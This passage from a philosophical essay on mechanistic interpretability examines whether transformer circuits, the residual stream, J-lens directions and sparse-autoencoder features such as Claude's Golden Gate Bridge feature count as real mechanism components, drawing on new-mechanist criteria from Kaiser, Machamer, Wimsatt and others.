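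Even a high score shows only that one head could affect another, so in Kaiser's terms the weights show an ability rather than an activity. As the Mechanistic Validity documentation acknowledges, the score does not show that the model uses the connection on any particular input.

### Backup heads and rival circuits

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the model's logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers labelled eight of these heads backup name movers. Four already behaved much like name movers before the knockout, while the others attended to the names in different ways. The researchers suspect that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, causes this backup behavior, but they did not test this.

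This is redundancy in the model itself, since the heads responded to the loss of the name movers as they respond to any change in the stream. Kaiser's checklist might exclude these heads from the mechanism of the undamaged model, but an explanation of why the damaged model still outputs "Mary" has to include them.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could do the IOI task with every other connection set to zero, and penalized the search for reusing connections it had already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. Across 20 such searches, 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

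Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several distinct mechanisms for the task and that, unlike backup heads, these are active in normal operation. But one of their measurements counts against the two circuits being independent. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were a working alternative, the model should still have been able to do the task. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit.

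An even smaller circuit shows that success in isolation can be misleading. It has three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. In isolation, it produces the right name 86.7% of the time. In the intact model, however, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which makes the model less likely to output "Mary".

A likely explanation is that the head has lost the inputs that would direct its attention, so it attends to all positions equally. It lowers the score of each name it attends to, and "John" occurs twice, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. If this is right, the circuit reaches the answer by a different method from the intact model's.

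Much of the variety among these circuits therefore seems to come from looseness in the method. The model has about 32,500 connections, and a circuit passes the accuracy test if it scores "Mary" above "John" by any margin. Chen and colleagues' own theoretical argument supports this reading. They treat the output as approximately the sum of the connections' contributions, and with so many connections, many different subsets add up to nearly the same total.

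A stricter test also makes the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues ran edge pruning, another search method, several times. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% when the method had to preserve only the choice between the two names, and 34% when it had to preserve the model's scores for the whole vocabulary. This fits the realist reply that Kaiser describes, since the stricter test specifies the phenomenon more precisely.

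A circuit's score can also depend on the kind of sentence it is tested on. In one set of results in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on sentences that mention the indirect object before the subject scored 0.87 on such sentences but only 0.54 on sentences with the reverse order. A circuit found on subject-first sentences did well on both. "Naming the indirect object" may therefore cover more than one phenomenon.

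Circuits are not arbitrary, though, because the choice of connections depends on what the model has to do, and not only on the words in the prompt. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five newer models. Circuits for arithmetic were similar whether the problems used numerals or number words, but they differed from the circuits for spelling out the same expressions. The researchers extracted all the circuits with one method, so the comparison does not show whether another method would choose the same connections.

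## The residual stream: a shared sum that is hard to classify

The heads that identify the indirect object affect one another only through the residual stream, as do all heads and MLPs in different layers. Yet the stream does no processing itself, which is why Elhage and colleagues think of it as a communication channel. It is hard to say which kind of component it is in a mechanism, or whether it is a component at all.

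### Five candidates

The stream could be an entity, a medium, a location, a state of the system or part of the organization. It is not an activity, because it produces no change until some unit reads it. Two useful comparisons from the body are the synaptic cleft, the gap that neurotransmitters cross, and the cytosol, the fluid inside a cell.

The stream fits Kaiser's checklist for entities fairly well, if we again drop the demand for a material object. The stream at one token position lasts from the embedding to the last layer. It has properties, namely its values along different directions, and it takes part in activities whenever a unit writes to it. It is weakest on robustness, because the same list of numbers would play a different role in a network with different weights, so the stream has little character apart from its place in the mechanism.

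Considered as a medium, the residual stream resembles the cytosol. Kaiser notes that in muscle contraction, calcium ions enter the cytosol and then bind to troponin, a protein that helps control contraction. But the ions remain separate particles, with calcium distinguishable from sodium, whereas writes to the stream merge into one vector. A medium can also be an entity, since the cytosol is a material thing that takes part passively.

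The stream is less like a location. Token positions behave somewhat like places, but within a position, the only locations are directions or subspaces. Elhage and colleagues note that a head typically works in a small subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces without interacting. The stream also can't be empty as a place can, because it has a value along every direction, and zero is one of the possible values. Machamer and colleagues would count the cleft's width as part of the mechanism in any case, because they include spatial features of the set-up.

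It is also natural to call the stream a state, since $x_\ell$ is the intermediate result of the computation at one position after $\ell$ layers. Kaiser classes states, processes and events as occurrents, which would put the stream in the same broad category as activities. But she requires activities to produce change, and the stream doesn't. A state must also be a state of something, and calling the stream a state doesn't specify what that is.

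The last candidate has the best argument behind it, because we can rewrite the network without a stream. Suppose layer $k$ produces internal outputs $h_k$ and writes $W_{\text{out}}^k h_k$. Ignoring normalization, what a later layer reads is

$$W_{\text{in}}^\ell x_\ell = W_{\text{in}}^\ell x_0 + \sum_{k<\ell} W_{\text{in}}^\ell W_{\text{out}}^k\, h_k$$

Elhage and colleagues call the products $W_{\text{in}}^\ell W_{\text{out}}^k$ virtual weights. These weights connect each layer directly to every later one, so the stream looks like a convenient way to represent these connections.

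Two facts count against eliminating the residual stream. The first is its limited width. Halfway through a typical 50-layer transformer, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is already 100 times its number of dimensions. Everything the virtual weights transmit has to fit through that one vector, which restricts what matrices they can be. The second is normalization. Each layer divides the stream by a number that depends on the length of the whole vector. The wiring diagram has to include that length, which is a property of the sum rather than of any single connection.

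### A write that disappears

Suppose a head in layer 2 writes +3 along a direction $u$. A neuron in layer 4 reads the value along $u$, subtracts 1, applies ReLU, and writes the result along a perpendicular direction $w$. Then layer 6 writes −3 along $u$. If nothing else affects these directions, the stream takes the following values.

| After layer | Along $u$ | Along $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
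| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 |

The two writes along $u$ cancel in the final sum. The head still mattered, because without it the neuron in layer 4 would have computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(0-1)=0$ and written nothing along $w$. Someone who looked only at the final vector would miss the head's contribution. Listing every term in the sum would reveal the +3 and the −3, but they might then credit two units with large effects on the output, even though those effects cancel exactly.

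Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in real models. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they read a value and write back its negative. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in their $W_{OV}$ matrices, which would have a similar effect. Elhage and colleagues suggest that these neurons and heads free up dimensions for reuse, though they may delete information only in some contexts.

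The table doesn't show whether layer 6 is an eraser of this kind. If it is, ablating the head leaves 0 along $u$ at the end, because layer 6 has nothing to erase. If layer 6 writes −3 for some unrelated reason, ablating the head leaves −3. Without ablation, these two possible networks pass through the same states on this prompt, even though their mechanisms differ.

The example makes it difficult to treat a write as a persisting entity. A neurotransmitter molecule stays the same molecule as it crosses the cleft, and if an enzyme breaks it down, fragments remain. The 3 along $u$ has no such identity, because two heads writing 2 and 1 would have produced the same stream, with no record of which head wrote which part. The stream persists as its values change, but the contributions are separate only in the units that made them.

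Productive continuity is less of a problem than it first seems. Machamer and colleagues want an activity for every arrow in a diagram, and no activity carries the 3 from layer 2 to layer 4. In the synaptic cleft, diffusion carries the neurotransmitter across. In the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues describe it, information stays until some layer deletes it. But Kaiser's example of an open ion channel shows that a mechanism can depend on a property staying the same, so the only arrows that need activities are the write in layer 2, the read and write in layer 4 and the write in layer 6. The network has all of these. The continuity runs through the intermediate states, so the final sum is a poor guide to it.

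### Rotating the stream

The stream has no equivalent of the elementwise nonlinearity that singles out individual neurons in an MLP. Let $R$ be any rotation, $W_{\text{in}}$ a matrix that reads from the stream and $W_{\text{out}}$ a matrix that writes to it. Replace $x$ with $Rx$, $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$, and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $RW_{\text{out}}$. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity, each unit reads what it read before, and the update becomes

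$$Rx + RW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}R^\top Rx) = R\left(x + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)\right)$$

Rotating the whole stream doesn't change the function the network computes. As *ARO* (2026) emphasizes, the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix must all share the same rotation. For example, if the stream is $(3, 0)$ and a neuron reads it with weights $(1, 0)$, the neuron receives 3. After a 45-degree rotation, the stream is $(2.12, 2.12)$, the weights are $(0.71, 0.71)$, and the neuron still receives 3.

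So no coordinate of the stream is a natural part, because "entry 412" refers to a different quantity in each of infinitely many equivalent networks. Directions could still be natural parts, because rotation preserves how they relate to the weights and to one another. When a rotation $R$ turns the direction $u$ into $Ru$, the units that wrote and read along $u$ now write and read along $Ru$.

Normalization limits this freedom slightly. Without it, we could replace $R$ with any invertible matrix, and even the angles between directions would be arbitrary. RMSNorm, a common type of normalization, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotations preserve that number, but stretching generally changes it. LayerNorm, an older type, first subtracts the mean of the entries. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this singles out the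 direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, so an arbitrary rotation no longer works. But we can move the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm and restores the symmetry. The direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ is also an unpromising candidate for a part of the mechanism, since subtracting the mean removes that component before any layer can read it.

### Why some coordinates stand out anyway

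The coordinates of a trained model don't look alike, although the symmetry predicts that they should. Tim Dettmers found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values.

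They measured the effect with kurtosis, which indicates how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features lay along random directions, the entries of an activation vector should look like samples from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but randomly rotating the same activations brought it almost exactly to 3.

A model trained with RMSNorm had tails at least as heavy, so LayerNorm was not the cause. The researchers then rotated the trained RMSNorm model's residual stream and adjusted the weights to compensate. The loss barely changed, differing much less than it does between models trained from different random starting points. This confirmed that the symmetry holds in a real model, even with rounding errors.

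Next they trained models with rotations built in. In one model, the stream used one set of axes and all the layers computed in another. The heavy tails appeared inside the layers but not in the stream. In a second model, every read and write had its own random rotation, and the tails almost disappeared. Both models performed about as well as the original, so the network's performance doesn't depend on favoured coordinates. They provisionally attributed the tails to Adam, a popular training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

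Adam depends on the choice of axes, as its first step shows. That step keeps roughly the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size. For the gradient $(2, 1)$, the step is proportional to $(1, 1)$. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes $(0.71, 2.12)$ and the step is again proportional to $(1, 1)$, but turning that step back to the original axes gives $(1.41, 0)$. Two equivalent networks would therefore move in different directions. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) demonstrated this for a related symmetry inside attention heads. Copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function diverged at the first step under Adam, and their $W_Q^\top W_K$ matrices ended up 56% apart. Under ordinary gradient descent, they differed only by rounding errors.

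*From Attention to Activation* (2024) provides direct evidence about outliers. It reports a kurtosis of 140 for a model trained with Adam, 70 with the similar algorithm RMSProp, and about 3 with stochastic gradient descent. The gradient-descent model also learned most slowly and made the worst predictions, so its kurtosis could be lower partly because it had learned less.

The large values may still be useful. Suppose the stream is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and a unit adds 9 to the first entry. The root mean square rises from 1 to 5.07, so RMSNorm shrinks each of the other three entries from 1 to 0.20. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that transformers rely on this rescaling and that outliers are essential to training, whereas Elhage, Lasenby and Olah regard the favoured axes as a side effect. Both could be right if the network needs a large component and Adam merely puts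 it on an axis, since rescaling depends only on the vector's length and a large component in any direction would produce it. In the later paper's experiment, supplying the rescaling through learned weights in front of the normalization removed the persistently large coordinate and lowered the peak activation from 1,960 to 988, which fits this explanation.

### Adding up and reading out

The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed four conditions for a property of a whole to be a mere aggregate of its parts, as a heap's mass is of its stones:

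1. Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for similar ones, leaves the property unchanged.
2. Adding or removing parts changes only its amount.
3. Taking the whole apart and regrouping the parts leaves it unchanged.
4. The parts do not cooperate with or inhibit one another in producing it.

If we hold the written vectors fixed, the stream meets all four conditions. The vectors give the same sum in any order or grouping, and removing one just subtracts it from that sum. By this standard, the stream has no organization of its own.

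The operations that the network applies to the stream do not meet the conditions. For example, suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$, where $s$ is the value along some direction. Two heads that each write 0.8 along that direction together produce an output of 0.6, but either head alone produces 0. This cooperation between writes violates the fourth condition. Softmax makes writes at different positions compete for attention. Normalization makes a write along one direction weaken the values along every other direction, as the outlier example showed.

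The order of the layers also matters, even though addition doesn't depend on order. If the neuron in layer 4 had come before the head in layer 2, it would have had nothing to read. And in a real run we can't hold the writes fixed, because each one depends on the sum so far. Wimsatt takes a failure of aggregativity as a sign that the arrangement of the parts matters. In a transformer, that arrangement is what the layers read and when.

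### When two layers have the same feature

If a researcher finds a "Rome" feature at layer 5 and another finds one at layer 12, have they found the same thing? There are at least three situations in which they might think so:

- A head writes along $u$ at layer 5, and nothing touches that direction before layer 12.
- A unit in layer 8 reads $u$, erases it and writes the same information along a new direction, $v$.
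- A unit in layer 8 erases $u$, and another in layer 10 writes along $u$ for unrelated reasons.

If we compare features by direction, they count as the same when the write persists and when an unrelated unit writes along $u$ again, but not when the network re-encodes the information. They would count as the same in that last case if we compared the inputs that activate them. For a mechanism, what later units can read matters most. A head in layer 12 that reads along $u$ cannot use information that has moved to $v$, even if the content is similar. When the network re-encodes information, it is clearer to say that one property of the stream caused another than to say that one feature survived.

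Directions do change with depth in practice. The logit lens, an older technique, applies the unembedding matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer, as if directions meant the same thing there as at the end. It works well in late layers and degrades in earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the drift with what they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They measure how a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final stream at the same position and later ones, and average over a thousand prompts:

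$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token in the vocabulary. Moving the stream along the "soccer" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "soccer" now or later.

Gurnee and colleagues compared these directions across the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the layers fell into an early block, a long middle block and a short late block. Their comparison used the similarities among the directions within each layer, which would stay the same if all the directions rotated together. The result therefore suggests that the middle layers arrange words in similar ways, but not that "soccer" keeps one direction. Directions with the same label can also have different roles in different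 layers. In one task, the model needed a concept's early-layer directions to avoid mentioning the concept, and the late-layer directions to name it.

Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024 to handle features that extend over several layers. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the stream at many layers at once and reconstructs all of them from a single set of feature activations:

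$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x_\ell + b\right), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^\ell f + b_\ell$$

Each feature has one activation (an entry of $f$) and a separate direction at every layer (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}^\ell$). A feature that persists across layers is therefore counted only once, and its direction can change gradually from layer to layer. A related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, has features that read from one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

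But using a crosscoder presupposes the identity that we wanted to test. If a property at layer 5 reliably causes a different property at layer 12, the two occur together, and the crosscoder can use fewer activations by merging them into one feature, which would hide a step of the mechanism. To check for such a step, researchers have to intervene between the two layers, for example by erasing the direction at layer 8 and seeing whether it returns.

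### The verbalizable part of the stream

Gurnee and colleagues also claim that the J-lens directions mark off a functionally distinct part of the stream, which they call the J-space. It contains only the vectors that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive coefficients. These vectors form a collection of thin cones rather than a subspace. All the directions together may span the whole stream, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions. The J-space component of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of its variance.

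Although small, this component has large effects. When the model had selected a sport but not yet named it, and was about to output "Soccer", replacing the "soccer" component with an equal amount of "rugby" made it output "Rugby". The researchers then split the model's full representations of various concepts into a J-space part, with about 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%. This smaller effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

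Ablating the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across a wide band of layers produced a similar contrast. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on problems with several silent reasoning steps fell almost to zero. These representations are also flexible. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The J-lens directions also align with the input weights of more downstream units than other directions do, which fits the idea that many units read them.

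There is also some evidence in the other direction, from task to component, as Craver's mutual manipulability requires. The researchers gave the model identical passages after different questions. "Past" appeared among the top J-lens readings when the model had to name the passage's tense, but not when it only had to continue the passage, even though the continuation was in the right tense. The changed prompt could still explain the difference, although the words at the measured positions were the same.

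The J-space is thus a good candidate for a functionally relevant component in Kästner and Crook's broad sense, which includes representations spread over many neurons. It is a poor candidate for an entity. Its boundary depends on how many directions researchers allow, a choice that Gurnee and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary, and the lens has directions only for concepts that fit in a single token. More importantly, the J-space does nothing that the whole stream doesn't also do, since units write to both and read from both. The J-space resembles calcium in the cytosol, where the ions are a small share of the fluid's contents and yet several proteins respond to them. But calcium ions are entities, while the contents of the J-space are values along directions. Having a strong "France" component, for example, is a very influential property of the stream.

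### Several streams at once

The claim that the stream does no processing depends on the architecture. In 2024, researchers at ByteDance proposed hyper-connections, which give each token position several parallel streams. If the rows of $X_\ell$ are the streams, one version of the update is

$$X_{\ell+1} = H X_\ell + b\,F(a^\top X_\ell)$$

The weights in $a$ combine the streams into one input vector for the layer $F$, and those in $b$ distribute the layer's output among the streams. The matrix $H$ mixes the streams with one another. An ordinary transformer has one stream and $H = 1$.

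A later variant from DeepSeek keeps the entries of $H$ non-negative and makes every row and column sum to 1, so mixing never changes the total across the streams. Mixing can still destroy information, even when no head or MLP writes anything. With two streams and every entry of $H$ equal to 0.5, values of 3 and 1 along some direction both become 2. The total is still 4, but the difference between the streams is lost.

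In this design, the weights in $H$ mix information between layers, so it doesn't simply stay where a unit put it. This mixing is an extra activity, and we have to attribute it to those weights, which belong to no head or MLP. Persistence in an ordinary transformer is the special case in which the mixing changes nothing.

### Writing as the activity

A new mechanist can give a good reply to all these difficulties by treating writing as the activity, heads and MLPs as the entities that perform it, and the stream as the entity they act on. Kaiser's checklist already allows entities to take part passively, so being inert doesn't disqualify the stream.

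The residual stream can be classified in the same way as the neuronal membrane that Machamer and colleagues describe. The membrane's voltage is also a shared sum, to which ions moving through many channels contribute, and each voltage-sensitive channel responds to the total. During a nerve impulse, the voltage rises to about +50 millivolts and then returns to its resting level. The final voltage doesn't show that an impulse occurred, although the neuron has released transmitter in the meantime. The membrane is still considered an entity, and the voltage is one of its properties. By the same reasoning, the vector $x_\ell$ is the state of the stream at one token position, directions are properties of that state, and the pattern of which components read which directions is the organization.

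Reading from the residual stream is harder to classify than writing to it. When an attention head reads the stream to compute a query, the stream neither acts nor changes. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's passive part has to undergo a change, so their description covers only writing. Kaiser's also covers reading, because a passive entity may "allow for or undergo" the activity, and the stream allows for reading.

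The comparison with the membrane is weakest for properties other than the stream's values. A membrane has a thickness and a chemical composition, and biologists can identify it without measuring its voltage. Apart from its values, the stream has only a width and a token position. These are enough to say which stream a head wrote to, so classifying the stream as a passive entity is defensible, but there is little to this entity beyond its states. Someone who finds that unconvincing could drop the entity and describe only the trajectory of states, as dynamical explanations of recurrent networks do.

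## Dictionary features: when is a learned feature a real part?

The residual stream has no natural coordinates, so researchers who want to describe it in terms of meaningful directions first have to find them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of such directions, called features, from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial language models. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it enough, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

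The feature came from a second network that the researchers trained on Claude's activations. Training that network again might have produced a different set of features, so finding this one doesn't by itself show that it is a part of Claude.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The second network is a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its input here is $x$, the residual stream at one token position halfway through the model.

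1. The encoder computes an activation for every feature in the dictionary. For feature $i$, it takes the dot product of $x$ with that feature's encoder weights, adds a bias and replaces a negative result with zero, so $f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$.
2. Most of these activations are zero. The few positive ones form a sparse code for $x$.
3. The decoder multiplies each activation by the feature's direction, $d_i$, and adds the results to a constant vector, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i d_i$.

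Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, averaged over many tokens:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The squared error keeps the reconstruction accurate. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which favours codes with little total activation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Some newer autoencoders, called TopK, have no penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

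Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the residual stream. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

Inside the autoencoder, a feature has its own incoming weights, nonlinearity and output, so it qualifies as an entity as easily as a curve detector does. But the autoencoder is not part of Claude, and Claude has no unit that computes $f_i$. It only has a residual stream with some value along the direction $d_i$. A claim that the feature is part of Claude's mechanism therefore has to be about that direction and what later layers do with it.

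### What the Golden Gate Bridge feature does

The feature's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge. It activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The researchers tried the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and in each one this feature had the highest average activation. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although they trained the dictionary only on text.

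To measure how specific the feature is, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations scored high, and the scores fell as the activations weakened. The researchers found it harder to measure how reliably the feature responds when a text concerns the bridge.

The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their strongest examples, because when the bridge feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. A commenter explains why this matters for mechanisms. Suppose a later feature combines the bridge feature with one for positive sentiment. Someone who understands only the bridge feature's strong activations will not understand what the later feature does when the bridge feature is weakly active.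 Templeton and colleagues answer that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a good reason to trust the label when explaining what Claude says about the bridge, but not when explaining everything the feature contributes to.

Clamping the feature, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value during the forward pass, tests its effects. Changing the activation from $f_i$ to $a$ changes the reconstruction by $(a - f_i)d_i$, so clamping moves the residual stream only along $d_i$. When the feature was clamped to ten times its maximum activation, the model generated first-person claims to be the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the same effect, with responses that begin to focus on the bridge as the feature's strength increases.

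Ten times a feature's maximum activation is far outside the model's normal range. Ablation provides evidence about what features do at ordinary strengths, and Templeton and colleagues tried it on other features. For the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", they set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". The two features with the largest effects respond to wanting to be alone and to sadness. Features for the word "alone" and for the "be" in "want to be" were among the most active but had smaller effects, so being active does not by itself make a feature relevant.

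### Tests of reality

Glennan (1996) required that a part be robust and real apart from its place in the mechanism. Kaiser notes that this requirement may not identify a mechanism's components. It can still help to rule out artefacts of a research method.

Wimsatt's version of robustness is that we should trust what several independent methods detect. The methods must be independent because methods that share a source of error can agree on something that isn't there. In 1983, Ian Hacking proposed a different standard, that people have good reason to believe in a thing when they can use it to affect something else. He became convinced that electrons are real when he learned that physicists sprayed them onto a metal ball to change its charge.

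Applied to dictionary features, these standards suggest several checks:

- A feature should reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random seed.
- It should survive changes to the size of the dictionary, the training text and the method.
- Other models trained on similar text should have a counterpart.
- The same procedure should not find equally good features in a network with random weights.
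- Changing the feature should have effects that its label predicts, and changing a random direction should not work as well.

The seed check is the easiest for a feature to pass, because only the autoencoder's initial weights vary. Templeton and colleagues trained only one dictionary of each size, so we cannot tell from their study whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature would pass this check.

### Retraining with a different seed

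In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same data in the same order. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

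Only 42% of the features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Across nine training runs of the Pythia dictionary, each with a different seed, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A clear description is therefore little evidence that a feature will appear in another dictionary.

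Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, extended the test by training 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They found that 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

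These results don't contradict the lower figures Paulo and Belrose found, because the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder weights to match. The threshold of 0.7 also calls for some caution, because it allows two "matching" directions to be up to 46 degrees apart. But in GPT-2's 768-dimensional stream, the best match for a given direction among 16,384 random ones would have a similarity of only about 0.14, so matches at 0.7 are not due to chance.

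Stable features also affect the model more. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the reconstruction, both its accuracy and GPT-2's predictions got considerably worse. Removing four times as many unstable features, to compensate for their firing less often, had little effect. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. So the seed test separates a reproducible group of features that matters to the model from a less important remainder, and doesn't discredit dictionary features as a class.

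### Can better training remove the disagreement?

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Features were much more stable in the older kind of autoencoder, which has a sparsity penalty like the one in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with 81% stable and only 0.3% unstable. But it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK autoencoder with about as many active features.

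The researchers also pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder. This shows that an autoencoder can be both accurate and stable, although a single training run may not achieve both.

Agreement is good evidence only if the runs could have disagreed. If researchers fixed the directions of two autoencoders at the same random vectors, the two would agree perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the model from this. Something similar may have happened with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every autoencoder in the collection. They think an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers of the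 Gemma 2 models probably depended on this.

There is less evidence about the other forms of variation. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust across two seeds, which also determined the samples of text. But training can be robust overall without every feature reappearing. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Seonglae Cho and others, who found that dictionaries agree more across seeds when they learn from text the model itself generated. They also cite Junxuan Wang and others, who identified corresponding features in language models with different architectures. A match between models may be stronger evidence than a match between seeds, because the models' own weights differ too. But it would show only that the models have similar features, not that each model's dictionary is the only good one.

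### When a subspace reappears but its features do not

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features are more than noise. Within one dictionary, they occupy fewer dimensions than stable features do, and the subspace they span is similar from seed to seed. Different runs seem to divide the same region of the stream into different features.

To check that this could happen, the researchers generated artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the runs tended to find a similar low-dimensional region.

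The reason is that many pairs of directions in a crowded plane can express the same vector, and the training loss may be nearly the same for each pair. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model. Where it does, the subspace is reproducible, but a single direction within it fails Wimsatt's test. Something similar could happen with curved families of features, which a dictionary of straight directions can divide up in more than one way.

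### Larger dictionaries: splitting, composition and absorption

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, often according to how much computing power they have, and this choice affects what they find. In the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature responds to tourist attractions in general, including the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. That dictionary also has a "San Francisco" feature, which splits into two features in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest.

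Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary is the right one. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not divide into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If a feature overlapped with those already there, the reconstruction usually got worse, because the combined dictionary counted the same information twice. Other features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Even the largest dictionaries miss a lot. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They estimate that a dictionary would need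 about a billion live features to have one dedicated to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

To test atomicity, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It broke many features into simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein decomposed into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. They suggest that the pressure towards sparsity produces such compounds, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" by perpendicular directions of length 1, and a blue square activates both fully:

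$$x = d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$$

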